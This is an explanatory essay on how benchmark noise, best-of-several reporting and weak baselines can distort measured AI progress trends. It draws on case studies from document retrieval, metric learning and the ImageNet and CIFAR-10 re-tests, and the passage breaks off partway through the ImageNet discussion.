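# Whether noise in individual comparisons distorts measured long-run AI progress trends

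## How luck can enter a trend line of AI progress

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mostly by giving successive models the same benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Researchers can then plot the scores against the models' release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope is the measured rate of progress in points per year. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that organisations choose models by their benchmark rankings and funding bodies use the rankings to assess progress.

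Every score also contains some luck. It would have been a little higher or lower if the test's makers had picked other questions or the model had run a second time. This variation is called noise because it doesn't reflect ability. Many published gains in AI are smaller than the noise in the scores behind them. People agree on this much, but they disagree about what happens to the noise when a trend line includes dozens of models over several years.

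On one view, luck hardly matters because some models get lucky and others unlucky, the errors average out, and old and new models keep roughly the same order when researchers score them on fresh test data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes seriously the complaint that researchers inflate scores by tuning their models to public tests. But in an essay on the same theme for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that model rankings replicate "to a surprising degree" from one dataset to another, even though the scores themselves do not. He limits this claim to the image-recognition tests of the 2010s. It does not extend to tests that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. The gaps between scores can also grow or shrink without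 changing the order, so a stable ranking is good evidence that later models are better but weaker evidence about how fast they improved.

The opposing view is that the errors tend to inflate scores, even when nobody cheats. Researchers and companies run a model several times, or build several versions of it (as companies did in private before publishing on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard), and report the result they like best. Xu and colleagues describe a "winner's curse", a term from the study of auctions. Whoever picks the model with the highest observed score is selecting partly for luck, so that score tends to overstate the model's ability. Xu and colleagues argue that this bias is largest when many models compete and the best are close together, which is how they describe the top of today's leaderboards. Keeping the test questions secret does not remove the bias, because the luck comes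 from which questions happen to be on the test.

Each view is right under certain conditions, and fairly simple arithmetic is enough to find them.

### Where the noise in a score comes from

If a test has N questions, each marked 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the score is the average mark. Researchers want to know how the model would do on all questions of that kind, but the N questions on the test are only a sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in such an average into two parts.

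Sampling error comes from which questions happen to be on the test. Wang gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if both models always answer a given question the same way, B's lead means very little, because another 100 questions from the same pool would typically change either model's score by about 5.

Run-to-run variation comes from the model. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Training also involves chance, so training the same model twice from different random starting points produces two somewhat different models.

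When a test marks answers right or wrong and allows one attempt per question, sampling error and the randomness of the answers together give the score a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the model's true success rate and N is the number of questions. The standard deviation is roughly how far a score typically falls from its long-run average. Wang applies the formula to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and gets a standard deviation of 4 points for a model that solves half of them. The same calculation gives 0.4 points for MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

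Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from public code repositories, where automated tests check a model's fixes. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one configuration, for example, DeepSWE-preview solved 28.8% of the problems on its worst run and 32.4% on its best. Setting the randomness to zero did not help, because the software that runs the models still does its arithmetic slightly differently each time, and one changed word early in an attempt can lead to a quite different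 repair. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be just luck.

These figures also give a rough size for each part of the noise. In that configuration, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula gives a total standard deviation of about 2.1 points for 500 problems at that success rate. Variances (the squares of standard deviations) add, so the draw of problems accounts for about 1.8 points. Averaging repeated runs would remove only the run-to-run noise, which is the smaller part.

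How noisy a score is depends heavily on the test. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives results from three runs of each model on every benchmark. The run-to-run standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks and 3.1 points on the noisiest one. A one-point gain is therefore solid on the larger benchmarks but close to meaningless on the noisiest, at least from a single run.

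### Trend lines and record series

A trend line is one of two common ways to summarize how scores change over time, and it uses all the models. The analyst plots each score against its date and finds the straight line closest to the points. The line has a level, which is how high the scores are, and a slope, which is how fast they rise. Luck can affect one without affecting the other, and much of the disagreement about noise comes from confusing the two.

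A record series consists of the best score published up to each date, and its latest value is called the state of the art, or SOTA. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Xu and colleagues counted 13 rises in the top score during 2025. Bad luck makes a score less likely to enter the series, while a lucky score that sets a record stays until another model beats it, so errors don't cancel as they would in a trend line through all the models.

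### Why averaging works

In a simple example, 20 models are released at even intervals over five years. Their true ability rises by 8 points a year, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. This much noise is realistic. The formula gives the same figure for a test of about 280 questions when a model answers half of them correctly, and the run-to-run figure for the noisiest Jais 3 benchmark is close to it.

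Neighbouring models are then about three months apart, and their true abilities differ by about 2 points. The noise in the difference between two scores is √2 times the noise in either one, or 4.2 points. As a result, the newer model gets the lower score in about three pairs out of ten, even though every model is better than the one before it.

The slope fares much better. Its standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate, is

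σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where σ is the noise in each score, t is a model's release date in years, t̄ is the average date, and Σ tells the analyst to add up the squared distances over all the models. In the example the sum comes to 46, its square root is 6.8, and 3 divided by 6.8 is 0.44 points a year. A 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. So the analyst who cannot tell one model from the next can still put the rate of progress at 8 points a year, give or take 0.9.

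*Optional Supplement to Chapter 27*, a statistics handout from the University of Texas, outlines the proof of this standard formula. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights (t − t̄)/Σ(t − t̄)² that are negative for models from before the mean date t̄ and positive for models from after it. If the errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the slope is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². Taking the square root gives the formula above.

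The trend's margin of error depends more on the time the models span than on how many there are. If the same 20 models were released over one year instead of five, each model's distance from the average date would shrink fivefold, and the margin of error would grow from 0.9 to about 4.3 points a year. Halving the original margin over the same five years would take about 80 models. The argument that noise averages out is therefore strong for long-run trends but weak for claims about the most recent quarter.

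Models' real abilities do not fall exactly on a trend line. A small, cheap model, for example, may come out late and score low for reasons other than luck. That scatter also belongs in σ and widens the interval. However, the interval is narrower when all the models answer the same questions, as they usually do, because if the questions happen to be easy, every score rises together and the slope barely changes. Wang found that on many tests the noise in the difference between two models' scores is about as large as the noise in one model's score, whereas independent errors would make it 1.4 times as large. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies that about half of the variance is common to both.

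But the calculation holds only if errors fall above and below the true score equally often. If the published scores are the ones that came out high by chance, adding models will not average out the errors.

### What selection does to the level and the slope

Suppose a researcher obtains k results with the same true score and independent noise of standard deviation σ, and publishes the best. The inflation of the published score is the average amount by which it exceeds the true score. If the noise is normally distributed, the inflation is a multiple of σ that depends only on k: 0.56 for the best of two, 1.16 for the best of five and 1.54 for the best of ten. With σ at 3 points, the inflation for the best of five is 3.5 points, or nearly half a year of progress in the example above.

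What does that do to the slope? Each reported score is the sum of three things: the true score, the inflation, and some leftover noise that averages zero. Since the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the scores, it splits into three pieces in the same way: the slope of a line through the true scores, the slope of a line through the inflation, and a remainder that averages zero. On average, therefore:

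measured slope = true slope + yearly change in inflation

The weights add up to zero because the models before the middle of the period balance those after it. Inflating every score by the same amount therefore doesn't change the measured rate of progress. If everyone always reports the best of five, every score is 3.5 points too high on average, but the measured rate is still correct.

Reporting the best of several runs distorts the trend when the practice changes over time. Suppose score inflation rises steadily from zero, when everyone reports a single run, to 3.5 points five years later, when everyone reports the best of five. This adds 0.7 points a year to the measured slope. How much that matters depends on the true rate of progress. If true progress is 8 points a year, the error is 9%, which would change few readers' conclusions. If true progress is 1 point a year, the error is 70%.

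More data will not reveal the problem. With 80 models instead of 20, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.45 points a year but the bias stays at 0.7, so the interval excludes the true rate more often than it includes it.

However, it is hard to keep increasing this inflation. Going from one run to two adds 0.56σ, while going from five to ten adds only 0.38σ and takes five extra runs. To keep raising the slope by the same amount, researchers would have to multiply their hidden attempts each year, rather than add a few.

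How much luck can inflate a result also depends on what the researcher is choosing between. Rerunning one model on the same questions varies only the run-to-run noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that this noise had standard deviations of between 0.7 and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, so picking the best of five runs would add between 0.8 and 2.1 points, well short of 3.5. A researcher who picks the most flattering of several tests also varies the questions, so luck can inflate the result more.

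### More entrants and a nearby ceiling

Even if every team in a contest submits one honest result, picking out the top score is a form of selection. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates this with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, that have to predict the tosses of a fair coin. The chance that a given classifier gets at least 90% of 20 tosses right is 0.0002. If 1,000 such classifiers enter a contest, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. That classifier would appear able to predict coin tosses, even though its score was due to luck.

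Møllersen and Holsbø then simulate a more ordinary contest, in which every classifier is truly 90% accurate and the test has 3,000 questions, which is large by the standards of many benchmarks. The expected top score is 91.35% with 100 entrants, 91.73% with 1,000, and 91.96% with 5,000. If a field grew from 100 entrants to 5,000 over some years, its record would be expected to rise by 0.6 points without any improvement in ability, because more entrants had a chance at a lucky score. That is trivial next to progress of 8 points a year, but it could account for several new records in a contest where records rise by a tenth of a point at a time. A larger test reduces the effect. With 1,000 entrants, the expected top score is 92.94% on a test of 1,000 questions and 90.96% on one of 10,000.

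These figures assume that entrants' errors are independent, but real teams train on the same data and often start from the same published model, so they tend to miss the same questions. Møllersen and Holsbø estimated a plausible amount of overlap from leading image classifiers, any two of which agree on 85% of images. With that overlap, the expected top score among 1,000 entrants drops from 91.73% to 91.40%. When they also let the entrants differ in ability, with the best still at 90%, it drops to 91.01%, so luck still adds a bit more than half as much as it did originally. They suggest that less overlap may be why young fields, where teams try very different methods, produce more overoptimistic results than mature ones. If so, inflation declines as a field matures, and by the slope identity, measured progress would be somewhat slower than actual progress.

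A lucky top score can hide real progress as well as give a false appearance of it. In one simulated contest, a newcomer with a true accuracy of about 91.1% faces 1,000 independent rivals with a true accuracy of 90%. The newcomer is better by the usual statistical standard, but has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the rivals' expected top score. A series of record scores may therefore stay flat for a while because the last record was lucky, then jump when someone beats it.

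Inflation can also shrink simply because models approach a perfect score. The noise in a right-or-wrong test is greatest when models answer half the questions correctly, and it disappears as they approach 100%, because a model that gets everything right cannot gain from luck. In the simulations with 1,000 entrants and 3,000 questions, a true accuracy of 85% gives an expected top score of 87.07%, an inflation of about 2.1 points. At 95%, the expected top score is 96.24%, an inflation of only 1.2 points. If true accuracy rises from 85% to 95% in five years, it gains 2 points a year, while the top score gains a little over 1.8. The trend line is then about 8% too flat, although every point on it is too high. On a new and very difficult test, the line is too steep at first, because the noise grows as scores rise from near zero towards 50%.

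### Three questions to put to each case

Luck can distort a measure of progress more when the measure adds up published gains than when it plots scores. When an analyst plots the scores of successive models on one test, the steps between them add up to the last score minus the first. A lucky score in between makes the step before it larger and the step after it smaller by the same amount, so it doesn't change the total. Luck doesn't cancel this way in published gains if each paper compares its own new method with its own run of an older one. Suppose 20 papers each report the better of two runs of a method that improves nothing, against a single run of the old method. With noise of 3 points, each paper will show an average gain of 1.7 points, and a reader who adds them up will count 34 points of progress where there was none. On a plot of the 20 scores, the same practice raises the whole line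 by 1.7 points but leaves its slope at zero.

Inflation in reported scores may grow over time because researchers make more hidden attempts, more competitors enter, or the field moves to smaller and noisier tests. It may shrink because scores approach the ceiling or reporting standards improve. Better reporting can make real progress look like stagnation while the standards are changing. If a field truly improved by 1 point a year, but over five years moved steadily from reporting the best of five runs to running once and reporting the result, its measured progress would be 0.3 points a year.

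An error shared by every model on the chart shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error shared only by models from certain years can change the slope. This can happen when test questions leak into the training data of all the recent models, or when a better scaffold becomes standard halfway through the period. In the example of 20 models over five years, giving each of the ten most recent models an undeserved 3 points raises the slope by about 0.9 points a year, as much as the entire margin of error. Adding another hundred models over the same five years, with the same undeserved 3 points for the more recent half, would narrow the margin of error but barely change the error in the slope.

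## Document search and metric learning: published gains that did not add up

Search engine researchers have had common tests since the early 1990s, so they can check whether a long run of published gains added up to real progress. Their standard problem is ad hoc retrieval, in which a system receives a new query and ranks a fixed collection of documents by likely relevance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the annual Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where teams receive the same documents and the same topics, often 50 of them, and submit their rankings, called runs. Human assessors then judge which of the highly ranked documents are relevant. The documents, topics and judgments form a test collection, which other researchers can use for years.

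The usual score is mean average precision, or MAP. For each query, the scorer goes down the ranking and, at each relevant document, works out what share of the documents so far are relevant. Average precision is the average of those shares over all the relevant documents, counting zero for each one the system missed. MAP is the average of that figure over all queries. A perfect system would score 1, and the good systems discussed here score around 0.3.

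### Ten years of improvements to search

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) asked what a decade of published improvements to ad hoc retrieval had achieved. They recorded the scores reported on TREC collections in papers from SIGIR, the field's main conference, for 1998 to 2008 and from a second conference, CIKM, for 2004 to 2008. A typical paper gives two scores, one for a baseline search system and one for that system with a new idea added. Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues count 108 papers in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short workshop version of the survey, and 90 of those papers focused on ranking quality.

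For each collection they plotted the scores against the year of publication and joined each paper's baseline to its improved score. Horizontal lines marked the best and the median of the runs that teams had originally submitted to TREC. On the TREC 7 collection, which dates from 1998, scores show no clear trend over the following decade. A paper's final score depended more on its baseline than on the year it came out. Across the collections, the baselines were often below the median original run, and only a handful of experiments beat the best one. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on TREC 7, higher than all but four of the results published since its release.

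The field missed this partly because its papers were hard to compare. Armstrong and colleagues restricted their survey to 11 basic collections, but researchers had cut and combined these into 83 different versions. A reader checking a new score would often have found no earlier score on the same version.

The best original run is a slightly unfair baseline, because the winner of a large contest is probably lucky as well as good. Armstrong and colleagues raise this objection, but reply that later researchers had ten years to beat the winner and the benefit of hindsight, since the original teams submitted their runs before anyone had judged the documents. The objection doesn't apply to the median run, because nobody picked it for its high score, and many of the results published in 2008 were below the median of a decade earlier.

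TREC's yearly winners are not directly comparable because some years' topics are harder than others. To account for this, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber, in a companion study, ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. Measured against these fixed systems, neither the median nor the best TREC entries had improved.

### How ten gains of 2 points can come to nothing

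Suppose a well-tuned version of the standard method scores 70 on some test. Ten research groups each add a new idea to a version they have barely tuned, raising its score from 68 to 70. All ten papers accurately report a gain of 2 points, and a reader who adds them up counts 20 points of progress, but the best available score has stayed at 70 throughout.

Each paper's claim has two parts:

reported gain = true gain + shortfall of the baseline

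The true gain is the new score minus the score of a well-tuned existing method, and the shortfall is how far the paper's baseline falls below that method. In the example, the true gain is 0 and the shortfall is 2. A reader who adds up the reported gains from ten such papers counts the shortfall ten times, while a plot of the ten new scores stays flat at 70.

*The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) examines an unnamed paper on neural networks for search. On Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004, the paper's stronger baseline had an average precision of 0.250 and its best new model reached 0.272, a reported gain of 0.022. Lin then carefully tuned BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, together with an established method that adds related words to the query. This combination scored 0.299. The baseline was therefore 0.049 too low and the true gain was −0.027,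 so the new model was worse than the older technology. Lin chose the paper as an illustration and notes that its main experiments used a different collection, so the case shows how the error arises but does not show how often it occurs.

Lin suspects the main cause is uneven effort. Researchers tune their own method thoroughly but have little reason to tune the baseline, since a stronger baseline makes their own gain look smaller.

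Statistical significance does not protect against weak baselines, because a significance test checks whether the draw of queries could explain the difference between two systems, not whether the weaker system was worth beating. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested this by applying nine methods for diversifying results to 71 runs from TREC's web search contests. Diversifying means reordering the results so that the top of the list covers several meanings of the query. One of the most successful methods significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak runs, 25 of the 42 middling ones and only 1 of the 10 strong ones. Several other methods made strong runs significantly worse. The pattern was much the same across another 30 runs with a different technique, for searching short social media posts.

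Gains can also fail to add up because two ideas solve the same problem. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of a search for "tragic love story" when Shakespeare wrote of "star-crossed lovers". A system that only matches exact words will miss the play. One team might fix this by adding related words to the query, and another by adding them to the documents. Each fix improves a system that has neither, but the second helps less once the first is in place. The two published gains would then add up to more than the gain from using both, even if both teams had tuned their baselines perfectly.

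### Replies and a second survey

Kharazmi and colleagues also found a weakness in the 2009 plots. A TREC topic has a short title, a longer description and a still longer narrative, so a system that uses all three has more information than one that uses only the title. The best original runs commonly used the full topic text, while many later papers used only titles. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared title-only results with the best title-only run, later papers had beaten it more than once on every collection. On two collections, most of the published results had beaten it. The claim that search had not improved at all was therefore too strong. The criticism of weak baselines held up better. In seven papers on diversification from 2010 to 2012, none of the baselines fell in the strong group.

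Ten years after the first survey, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) published another, *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, which covered only Robust04. They found 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with usable scores and took the highest score from each, a choice that favours the papers. There was still no obvious upward trend. In 36 papers the baseline scored below 0.258, the median of the original runs, and in 25 even the best new result fell below it. Only six papers beat the best original run, which had scored 0.333, and the highest score of all, 0.369, was from 2009. Some papers aimed for speed or other goals instead of a higher score, but that hardly explains why none of the others had passed the 2009 score by 2018.

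Yang and colleagues then added five neural ranking models to a well-tuned older system. Only one produced a significant gain, from 0.303 to 0.315. So neural methods could improve on a strong baseline, though less often than the literature suggested.

Real progress showed up on a common test soon afterwards. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text before being adapted to a particular task. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* recounts that at TREC 2019, systems based on BERT scored substantially higher than earlier neural models, across different teams' implementations. Lin withdrew the earlier criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), a recantation written for the December 2019 issue of the journal that had published the original attack. The flat plots therefore did not mean that the tests were unable to register an improvement. Adding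 up published gains would have shown steady progress both before and after BERT, hiding the difference between the two periods.

But shared tests have their own bias. Assessors judge mainly the documents that the original systems ranked highly, and the scorer usually treats the rest as irrelevant, so a later system that finds good documents elsewhere may get no credit for them. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) examined a collection on which BM25 still beat every neural model tested. After the researchers removed very short documents and judged more of the results, the neural models' scores rose by as much as 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but BM25 stayed ahead. A change that large is a reason to be cautious about any flat trend measured on a single old collection.

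### Metric learning: a rerun on equal terms

Metric learning trains a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same kind get more similar lists than images of different kinds. Given a picture of a bird or a person, a program can then find more pictures of the same species or person by looking for the closest lists, even if that species or person was not in the training data.

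Many papers in the field propose a new loss function, the formula that measures the network's error and that training tries to minimize. Two of the oldest, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss takes three images at a time and requires the first to be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one by a set margin. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined the claims that newer losses far outperformed these two. Many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

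They found several faults in how papers made the comparison:

- **Unequal networks.** Researchers usually start from a network that someone has already trained on a large set of general images. On CUB200, a set of bird photographs, a network called GoogleNet finds a bird of the right species first 41.1% of the time before any metric learning takes place. ResNet50 does so 48.7% of the time. One widely cited paper from 2017 used ResNet50 for its own method and compared the result with rivals that used GoogleNet.
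- **Tuning on the test data.** Most papers split the data into a training half and a test half and kept nothing back for tuning. They checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest one.
- **No confidence intervals.** Most papers gave none, although their gains over earlier methods were often only a few points.

Some papers left out details of their methods. The published code for one method from 2019 froze part of the network during training, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this was worth 2 points on CUB200.

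The largest error, though, was in the old methods' scores. Musgrave and colleagues trace some of these to a 2016 paper whose version of the contrastive loss used only N/2 pairs from each batch of N images, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. The paper's triplet loss used a margin of 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1. Later researchers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves.

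Musgrave and colleagues compared 13 losses themselves, using the same starting network, image processing and amount of tuning for each. They tuned each loss for 50 rounds on the training half of the data and used the test half only at the end. They then trained each loss ten times with its best settings and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval. The table gives the percentage of test images whose closest neighbour was of the same kind, for birds, cars and products from online shops. The "best later loss" is whichever loss from 2016 to 2019 did best on that dataset.

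| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best later loss | Gain over contrastive | Gain over triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.13 | 64.24 | 67.73 | −0.40 | +3.49 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.78 | 79.13 | 85.52 | +3.74 | +6.39 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.12 | 72.65 | 76.20 | +3.08 | +3.55 |

On the bird dataset, none of the later losses beat the contrastive loss from 2006. The largest relative gains in the table are about 5% over the contrastive loss and 8% over the triplet loss. The claimed improvements of 100% were impossible against a competent baseline, because a score of 68% cannot be doubled.

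Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend in their results as a relatively flat line. That is fair as a contrast with the published claims, but on two of the three datasets the best newer losses score 3 or 4 points higher than the older ones, well outside the confidence intervals. This progress was a small fraction of what the papers had reported.

Their intervals also help separate luck from the other faults. For the contrastive loss on CUB200, the interval is 0.31 points either side of the ten-run average, which implies a standard deviation of about half a point for single runs. Publishing the best of five runs would then raise the reported score by a little over half a point. That matters when two recent methods are a point apart, but an increase that size is too small to make a gain of 5% look like one of 100%.

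### When the old scores are too low

Plotting the published scores was enough to show that the gains in document search did not add up, but in metric learning the methods had to be rerun. When Musgrave and colleagues plotted the accuracies reported in the papers over time, the line rose steeply. It became roughly flat only when they plotted the results of their reruns.

The difference lies in where the early scores came from. TREC had kept the results of teams that were trying to win at the time, so the plots for document search began at a realistic level. For the metric learning plot, Musgrave and colleagues gave the two 2006 methods the average scores that later papers had reported for them, and those papers had mostly used poor versions of the methods. The later points benefited from better networks and from tuning on the test data. Because the early scores were too low and the late ones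 too high, the error changed over time and made the slope too steep. Plotting absolute scores protects a trend from weak baselines only if none of the plotted scores comes from a weak baseline.

Rerunning old methods has limits too. One set of conditions may not suit every method. For example, a loss called FastAP was among the weakest on CUB200 with batches of 32 images, but it matched the others when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size to 256. A rerun that gives every method the same network also measures only what the loss functions contributed. Replacing a 2014 network with a better one did improve image search, but the papers wrongly credited that improvement to the new loss.

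Later work has not settled how the methods compare. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (DeMoor and Prevost, 2024) tested a new loss and several other recent ones under the same protocol, with ten runs and 95% intervals, but noted that no one had yet done a full new reality check. Even the order of the two oldest methods is in dispute. *Comparing Contrastive and Triplet Loss* (Zeng, 2025) found the triplet loss consistently better, including on the bird and car datasets where Musgrave and colleagues had put the contrastive loss ahead by 3.9 and 2.7 points. If the choice of set-up can reverse the order of two methods after almost twenty years of use, a 2-point gain over someone else's version of either is weak evidence of progress.

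### How far the two cases generalise

A weak baseline scores low every time, so its effect does not average out as noise does, and more data only makes the gain over it look more certain. Both noise and weak baselines push reported gains upwards when researchers can choose what to publish, so neither document search nor metric learning gives a clean estimate of how much luck alone distorts measured progress. The metric learning figures suggest that luck was the smaller problem, at least in that field.

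Two fields also don't show how common the pattern is. Musgrave and colleagues list similar critiques of recommender systems, image generation and methods for shrinking neural networks, but sceptics tend to investigate fields they already suspect, so the list can't be used to estimate a rate. Kharazmi and colleagues point to speech recognition as a counterexample, where researchers charted steady gains in accuracy over many years. Armstrong and colleagues found another in the original search survey. Published scores kept rising on a 2003 TREC task called topic distillation, which asks for the key web pages on a broad subject, in the same conferences and over some of the same years in which ad hoc retrieval appeared not to improve.

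## ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle: the same models scored on fresh test data

The strongest evidence that long-run trends in AI can be reliable comes from image classification, in which a program names what a picture shows. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed on two public datasets. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 categories, and most researchers tested their models on the same 50,000 images.

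Anyone could download the test images with their labels and score a model as often as they liked. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and each of those papers involved many more unpublished tests. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the ones with the highest test score is partly choosing settings that happen to suit those particular images, which is called test-set overfitting. If it got worse over the years, it inflated later scores more than earlier ones, and the trend line is too steep.

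In principle this is easy to check. Someone has to collect new images of the same kind and score the old models on them.

### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for both datasets. They followed the original recipes as closely as they could, so that the new images would differ from the old ones only in being new. For CIFAR-10, they selected images with the same keywords from the larger collection it came from, and two team members followed the original labelling instructions to produce a set of 2,000. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures from about the same period as the originals, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed the right object, and ended up with 10,000.

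Next they scored a decade's worth of models on the old and new images. They downloaded trained models where they could, and otherwise mostly trained them using the original developers' code. Both scores for a model come from the same trained copy, so the comparison doesn't depend on the score reported in the original paper.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues illustrate the size of the ImageNet drop with a score that counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the model's five best guesses. The best model fell from 96% to 90% on this score. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest had reached 89%, so the drop was equal to about five years of progress.

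The order of the models, however, hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Old rank | Old accuracy | New accuracy | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 16 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 30 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 1 | 82.9 | 72.2 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 4 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 1 |
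| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 21 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 43 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 64 | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 |

On the new images, ImageNet's top model fell to third and the fourth-best model rose to first. But the two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old images, and they scored the same on the new ones to the nearest tenth of a point.

### Three possible reasons for the drop

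Recht and colleagues split each model's drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalization gap

The adaptivity gap, which includes any test-set overfitting, is the amount by which the old score exceeds the model's true accuracy on images of the old kind. The distribution gap is the model's true accuracy on images of the old kind minus its true accuracy on images of the new kind, so it is positive if the new images are harder. The generalization gap comes from luck in the draw of the new images. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most 1 point to either side, so this gap cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

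The remaining explanations for the drop are overfitting and harder images. One model's drop isn't enough to tell them apart, but comparing the drops of many models is. Overfitting should cause larger drops in later models, because their developers could build on years of earlier results on the same test images. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern if the new images are simply harder.

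Recht and colleagues also showed that accuracy depends heavily on which images are chosen. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, with stricter rules about how many workers had to recognize the object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old score on the main new test set, 3.2 points below on the stricter one, and 2.1 points above on the strictest. The labels were correct in all three, but some images were much easier for the models than others.

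### Why the slope matters

When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against old, the models fell close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, a gain of 1 point on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. Any part of a gain that came from overfitting would have disappeared on the new images. For example, if a fifth of every gain had been overfitting and the new images had been just as hard as the old, the slope would have been 0.8.

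Inflated scores distort the measured rate of progress if the inflation grows over time, but not if it stays constant. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting might have raised every model's score by about the same amount, which their data couldn't show. Such an increase would affect only the level of the trend.

A harder test leaves more room for improvement, so a slope above 1 doesn't show that real progress was faster than measured progress. Cuda-convnet, an early neural network, got 11.5% of the old CIFAR-10 images wrong and 22.5% of the new ones. The best model got 1.6% and 4.5% wrong. A later model could therefore gain at most 11.5 percentage points over cuda-convnet on the old test, but up to 22.5 on the new one.

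Recht and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on the whole test is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

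Applying the inverse of Φ to each accuracy puts scores on a scale where equal gains in skill produce equal gains in score, even near 100% accuracy. On this scale, plotting new scores against old ones gives a straight line with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much difficulty varies within the old and new tests. If difficulty varies equally on both tests, the slope is 1, however much harder the new images are on average.

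Recht and colleagues found that this scale fits their data better than plain percentages do. Converting the CIFAR-10 scores in the table gives a gain of 0.94 from cuda-convnet to the best model on both the old and new images. The slope of 1.69 therefore seems to come mostly from the harder images, and the progress carried over in full. For ImageNet, the gain from AlexNet to PNASNet is 0.79 on the old images and 0.74 on the new. That 6% shortfall could reflect a little overfitting or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

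### How noise made the new ImageNet images harder

Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old ImageNet images using selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who picked an image as a correct example of its category. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures had to come from that range.

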